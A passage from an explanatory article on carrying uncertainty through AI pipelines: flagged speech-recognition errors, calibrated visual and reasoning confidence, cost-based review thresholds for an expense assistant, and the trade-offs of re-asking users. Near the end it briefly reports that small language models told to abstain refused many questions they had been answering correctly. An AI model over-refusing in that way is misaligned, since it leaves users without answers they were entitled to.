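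They also tried listing the doubtful words in the prompt and telling GPT-3.5 to change only those. On a separate set of recordings, this lowered the error rate from 8.51% to 7.55% at best, compared with 6.65% when the model could change any word. The restriction may explain the difference, because it kept the model from correcting words the recognizer had misheard with high confidence.

### Passing on the cause of the doubt

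More recent work passes on the location and likely cause of an error. In *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), Peng, Ma and colleagues trained small networks to read the internal vectors of a speech recognizer and flag three problems: words that were unclear in the audio, words that were clear but unfamiliar to the recognizer, and words missing from the transcript. GPT-5.2 used the flagged transcript to generate questions for the speaker, which could request a repetition if there was noise or a spelling if the word was unfamiliar.

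On clear recordings of financial calls, these networks flagged 58.0% of the wrong words. A confidence score based on the recognizer's entropy flagged 23.7% at the same false-alarm rate, about 4% of the correct words. But on one of four unfamiliar collections, the entropy score flagged 75.0% of the errors and the networks only 43.6%.

Scores attached to words also don't reveal omissions, because a missing word has no score. The network trained to detect omissions found between 20% and 63% of them, depending on how Peng and colleagues had distorted the recording. Similarly, if a receipt reader skips the line for wine, every line it does pass on may still have a high score. Coverage data, such as the number of printed lines on the receipt, could expose the gap.

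After up to three rounds of questions, the word error rate fell from 17.6% to 12.1% on noisy financial calls and from 6.1% to 4.7% for speakers with Indian accents. GPT-5.2 also simulated the speaker, and a synthetic voice with no accent read its replies. When the voice imitated the original accent, the error rate for speakers with Indian accents was 5.2%.

Peng and colleagues compared this with giving GPT-5.2 an n-best list and no chance to ask questions. The list worked about as well on clear, read speech but noticeably worse with noise or accents. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the flags, since only one of the two systems received new information from the speaker. Even when the cause was misdiagnosed, sentences kept about 60% of the improvement. Most of the remaining harm came from errors that no network had flagged.

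### Comparing a score, a text and a hidden state

In June 2026, Shi and colleagues compared several forms of hand-off on the same task. Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, answered HotpotQA questions by writing a web search query and reading the results. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used the semantic entropy of those answers to label the question as high or low uncertainty. A downstream predictor then received one answer, with or without a record of Qwen's uncertainty, and had to predict the label.

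| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The order supports the argument that an answer alone leaves out much of the uncertainty behind it, but the accuracies are less impressive than they look. Of the 600 questions that Shi and colleagues analyzed by difficulty, 79% counted as high uncertainty. If the comparison used the same labels, a predictor that always guessed "high" would be about as accurate as the one given the description.

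The score's result also depends on which score the predictor receives. The labels come from semantic entropy, so passing on the semantic entropy itself would give an AUROC of 1. The 0.667 therefore shows that one particular score was a poor summary, not that a single number must lose this much information. A single number does leave out the reason for the doubt, but this test didn't measure that loss.

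The labels also measure whether the answers varied, not whether they were right. An upstream model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as certain, and a predictor that recovers this label perfectly would pass that false certainty downstream. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues gave several language models upstream outputs with and without an uncertainty signal, and every model was less overconfident with the signal. But the comparison in the table, the main evidence for hidden states, covers only one small model.

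Developers could pass on a hidden state by training a probe that reduces it to a score, converting it into a few extra vectors in the downstream model's prompt, or copying part of the upstream model's internal state directly. The last two keep more of the information, but they require access to both models and some way to make one model's vectors usable by the other. That rules out most systems that combine models from different companies. Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary when people need to inspect the doubt.

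### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

A vision-language model can report doubt about the picture separately from doubt about its reasoning. *VL-Calibration*, from April 2026, trains a model to describe the picture, reason from the description, answer, and give each of the first two stages a confidence from 0 to 10. With v for the visual confidence and r for the reasoning confidence, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

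Φ = 2vr / (v + r)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. If the expense assistant assigns a confidence of 0.2 to the photograph and 1.0 to its arithmetic, the overall confidence is 0.33, while an ordinary average would be 0.6.

Training the visual score is difficult because nobody has marked which descriptions are correct. The method substitutes a signal from the model's own behavior:

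1. Hide a random 80% of the picture's patches and measure how much the model's token probabilities for the same description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the picture.
2. Calculate the average entropy of the tokens in the description when the whole picture is visible. A low value means that the model was sure of its wording.
3. Subtract the logarithm of the entropy from the logarithm of the change, and rescale the result to a value S between 0 and 1.

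Apart from a small adjustment to individual tokens, the model then receives the reward

R = Y − 2(Φ − Y)² − 0.4(v − S)²

where Y is 1 or 0, as in the Brier score. On average over thirteen benchmarks, the calibration error of Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 0.421 to 0.098, while the best rival method reached 0.167. The AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763, compared with 0.694 for the rival, and accuracy was slightly higher than with the rival too.

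When the model gave two separate scores but training used only the overall confidence, the calibration error was 0.164, almost the same as the rival's. Adding the visual signal lowered the error to 0.121, and the adjustment to individual tokens lowered it further to 0.098. Using an ordinary mean instead of the harmonic mean gave an error of 0.145.

One objection is that S comes from the same model whose visual perception is in question. Suppose the encoder turns the folded 8 into vectors that look like a clear 3. The model writes "36.00" with low entropy. Hiding most of the photograph removes the total, so the probabilities change a lot. Both measurements then suggest that the model perceived the image accurately, and training raises the visual score for a misread amount.

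The signal is better suited to detecting other faults. If the model writes a familiar number without using the picture, hiding the patches changes little, so S is low. If the encoder keeps enough of the digit to make both 3 and 8 plausible, the entropy is high and S is also low. Rewarding the model for correct overall confidence can also teach it that small print often causes wrong answers, but it learns only an average error rate, which does not pick out the folded receipt.

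The reported tests fit this objection. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether 1,500 descriptions were correct, and S separated the correct ones from the incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746, which leaves many errors undetected. In a hand-checked sample of the trained model's answers, visual hallucination was the most common cause of high-confidence errors.

On one set of mathematics problems, removing the pictures lowered the trained model's average confidence from 0.834 to 0.218, and the rival's from 0.937 to 0.532. This is the most encouraging result, but a missing picture is easy to detect from the input, so the result is only weak evidence that the visual score would fall when a digit is misread.

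An outside judge with a different encoder could supply better labels, but the developers estimate that using Gemini 3 Pro to judge every description would cost $43,200 per training run. For receipts, a company's accounts are a cheaper source, since they already contain many amounts that someone has checked.

### When a check is worth its cost

A score helps only if someone sets a sensible rule for using it. Suppose a misread amount costs the company €600 on average, and having a person check a receipt costs €10 and always finds the true amount. Half of the readings have a score of 99%, half have 60%, and both scores are accurate.

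| Policy | Cost of checks | Expected losses | Total per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every reading | €0 | €123 | €123 |
| Check every reading | €10 | €0 | €10 |
| Check only the 60% readings | €5 | €3 | €8 |

Trusting everything is expensive because 20.5% of the readings are wrong, and 0.205 × 600 = 123. Without the score, the best policy is to check every receipt, so the score saves €2 per claim. In general, a reading with confidence q is worth checking if the expected loss is larger than the cost of the check:

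(1 − q) × 600 > 10, which means q < 98.3%

This threshold is far above the 50% or 80% that developers might choose by intuition, because a mistake costs 60 times as much as a check. Such a high threshold also makes the result sensitive to small errors in scores near the top of the scale. The next table changes only the reported scores and keeps the readings as accurate as before.

| Reported scores | What the rule does | Total per claim |
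|---|---|---|
| 99% and 60% (accurate) | Checks the doubtful half | €8 |
| 95% and 50% (too low) | Checks everything | €10 |
| 99.5% and 99% (too high) | Checks nothing | €123 |

The overconfident score ranks the receipts as well as the accurate one, so the two have the same AUROC, but using the overconfident score costs €115 more per claim. Developers can correct it with a sample of checked receipts, which would show that readings marked "99%" are right only 60% of the time.

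A change in the receipts can cause problems that a new threshold on the old scores won't fix. If a software update lowers the true accuracy of the "99%" readings to 95%, checking only the doubtful half costs 5 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 600 = €20, and checking everything would again be cheaper. Checking a small random sample of high-scoring receipts would reveal the change.

Ranked alternatives can reduce the cost further. Suppose a misreading causes a loss only if it changes the decision, and on half of the doubtful receipts both candidate amounts lead to the same decision. The system can skip those checks, which lowers the cost of checking from €5 to €2.50. This works only if the true amount is one of the candidates.

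### Second readings

A second reading can replace a person's check if it provides new evidence. Suppose a second reader is also right on 60% of smudged digits, and its errors are independent of the first reader's. If both readers always mistake the digit for the same wrong one, they agree on the right digit 36% of the time and on the wrong one 16% of the time, so an agreed reading is right in 36 / 52 ≈ 69% of cases. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the nine other digits, the figure is 95%. Both figures are below the 98.3% threshold, so an agreed reading would still be worth checking.

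The system in *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM* (2025) aligns the transcripts of three speech recognizers, marks where they disagree, and passes the result to a small language model, which needed extra training to use it. The disagreement is informative, but all three recognizers process the same recording and may fail on the same noise.

A new recording removes that shared cause. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) built a system that asks a speaker to repeat only a few doubtful words. They trained its scorer by comparing a recognizer's transcripts from a distant microphone with its transcripts from one close to the speaker. The scorer therefore predicts whether a clearer recording would change the transcript, rather than whether the transcript is wrong. These predictions can differ when the recognizer confuses words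 that sound alike, because repeating them would not fix the error.

For each token, the scorer estimates the probability e of an error that a repetition would fix, the probability d that this error consists of missing words, and the number ℓ of missing words. The expected number of corrected errors is

m = e × [(1 − d) + d × ℓ]

With e = 0.5, d = 0.4 and ℓ = 3, that is 0.9 errors. The system weighs this benefit against a fixed penalty for each interruption and a smaller one for each repeated word. It then quotes the words on either side of the gap and asks what came between them.

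Parashar and colleagues calculated burden per minute by counting each interruption as 1 and each repeated word as 0.05, so five interruptions and 20 repeated words make a burden of 6. At a burden of about 6, the system removed 16% of the word errors in recorded meetings when the replies came from the speakers' headset microphones, and 23% when they came from a synthetic voice. With Peng and colleagues' detectors, the same system needed a burden of 9 for the first reduction and 8 for the second. All the replies were simulated, and real speakers may rephrase instead of repeating.

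Gemini 3.8 Flash removed only 6% of the errors when it corrected an n-best list with no interruptions. Even a perfect choice from the list would have removed at most 28%, because every version on it came from the same poor recording.

The equivalent for the expense assistant is to ask for another photograph. If that costs €2 of the employee's time and always produces a clear picture, which the reader reads correctly 99% of the time, the expected cost per doubtful receipt is €2 + 0.01 × €600 = €8, slightly less than the €10 check.

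### Rules that stop the chain

If the language model receives a score, it still has to interpret it, and earlier experiments with tools showed that a raw score in the prompt often doesn't help. Ordinary software can apply a rule before the model acts. For the expense assistant, it could

- hold the payment if the reader's score is below 98.3% and another candidate amount would change the decision;
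- repeat the currency call if the exchange rate is more than a day old;
- stop if no retrieved policy was valid on the date of the dinner.

Naderi and colleagues used a rule of this kind to filter which sentences GPT-4 could change, so GPT-4 did not have to judge the recognizer's confidence. The fluency of the rest of the chain does not affect how such rules respond. The rules can also use thresholds with a joint guarantee when the conditions for that guarantee hold.

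A rule can act only on the uncertainty it receives, so the folded bill gets through if the reader gives "36.00" a score of 99%. A system that asks questions also needs a limit on the number of rounds. Peng and colleagues stop after three. When an expense system reaches its limit, it should pass the claim to a person instead of guessing.

### Too many warnings

Warnings become less informative as the upstream component improves. A detector like the one Peng and colleagues tested on financial calls flags 58% of wrong words and 4% of correct ones. If 200 of 1,000 words are wrong, it raises about 148 flags, 78% of which mark real errors. If a better recognizer gets only 50 words wrong and the detector's rates stay the same, the detector raises 67 flags, and only 43% mark real errors.

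People who see many false warnings may check less carefully. Suppose a €10 check catches 95% of errors when a person checks only the doubtful half of the receipts, but 85% when they check all of them. Checking everything then costs about €28 per claim, made up of €10 for the check and 0.15 × €123 ≈ €18 for missed errors. Checking only the doubtful half costs €14, with €5 for checks, €3 for errors in the unchecked half and €6 for errors the person misses. A score that identifies the doubtful receipts therefore saves about €14 per claim, compared with €2 if checks caught every error.

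Language models can also react too strongly to warnings. In the experiments with retrieved documents, an instruction to abstain when the passages were insufficient made small models refuse many questions they had been answering correctly. Attaching a warning to one doubtful amount avoids some of this overreaction because it doesn't cast doubt on the other amounts.

Parashar and colleagues warn that a system like theirs could interrupt people more often if their accents are rare in the training data, though they did not measure this. An expense assistant could similarly interrupt employees more often if they travel to countries whose receipts rarely appear in the receipt-reading model's training data.
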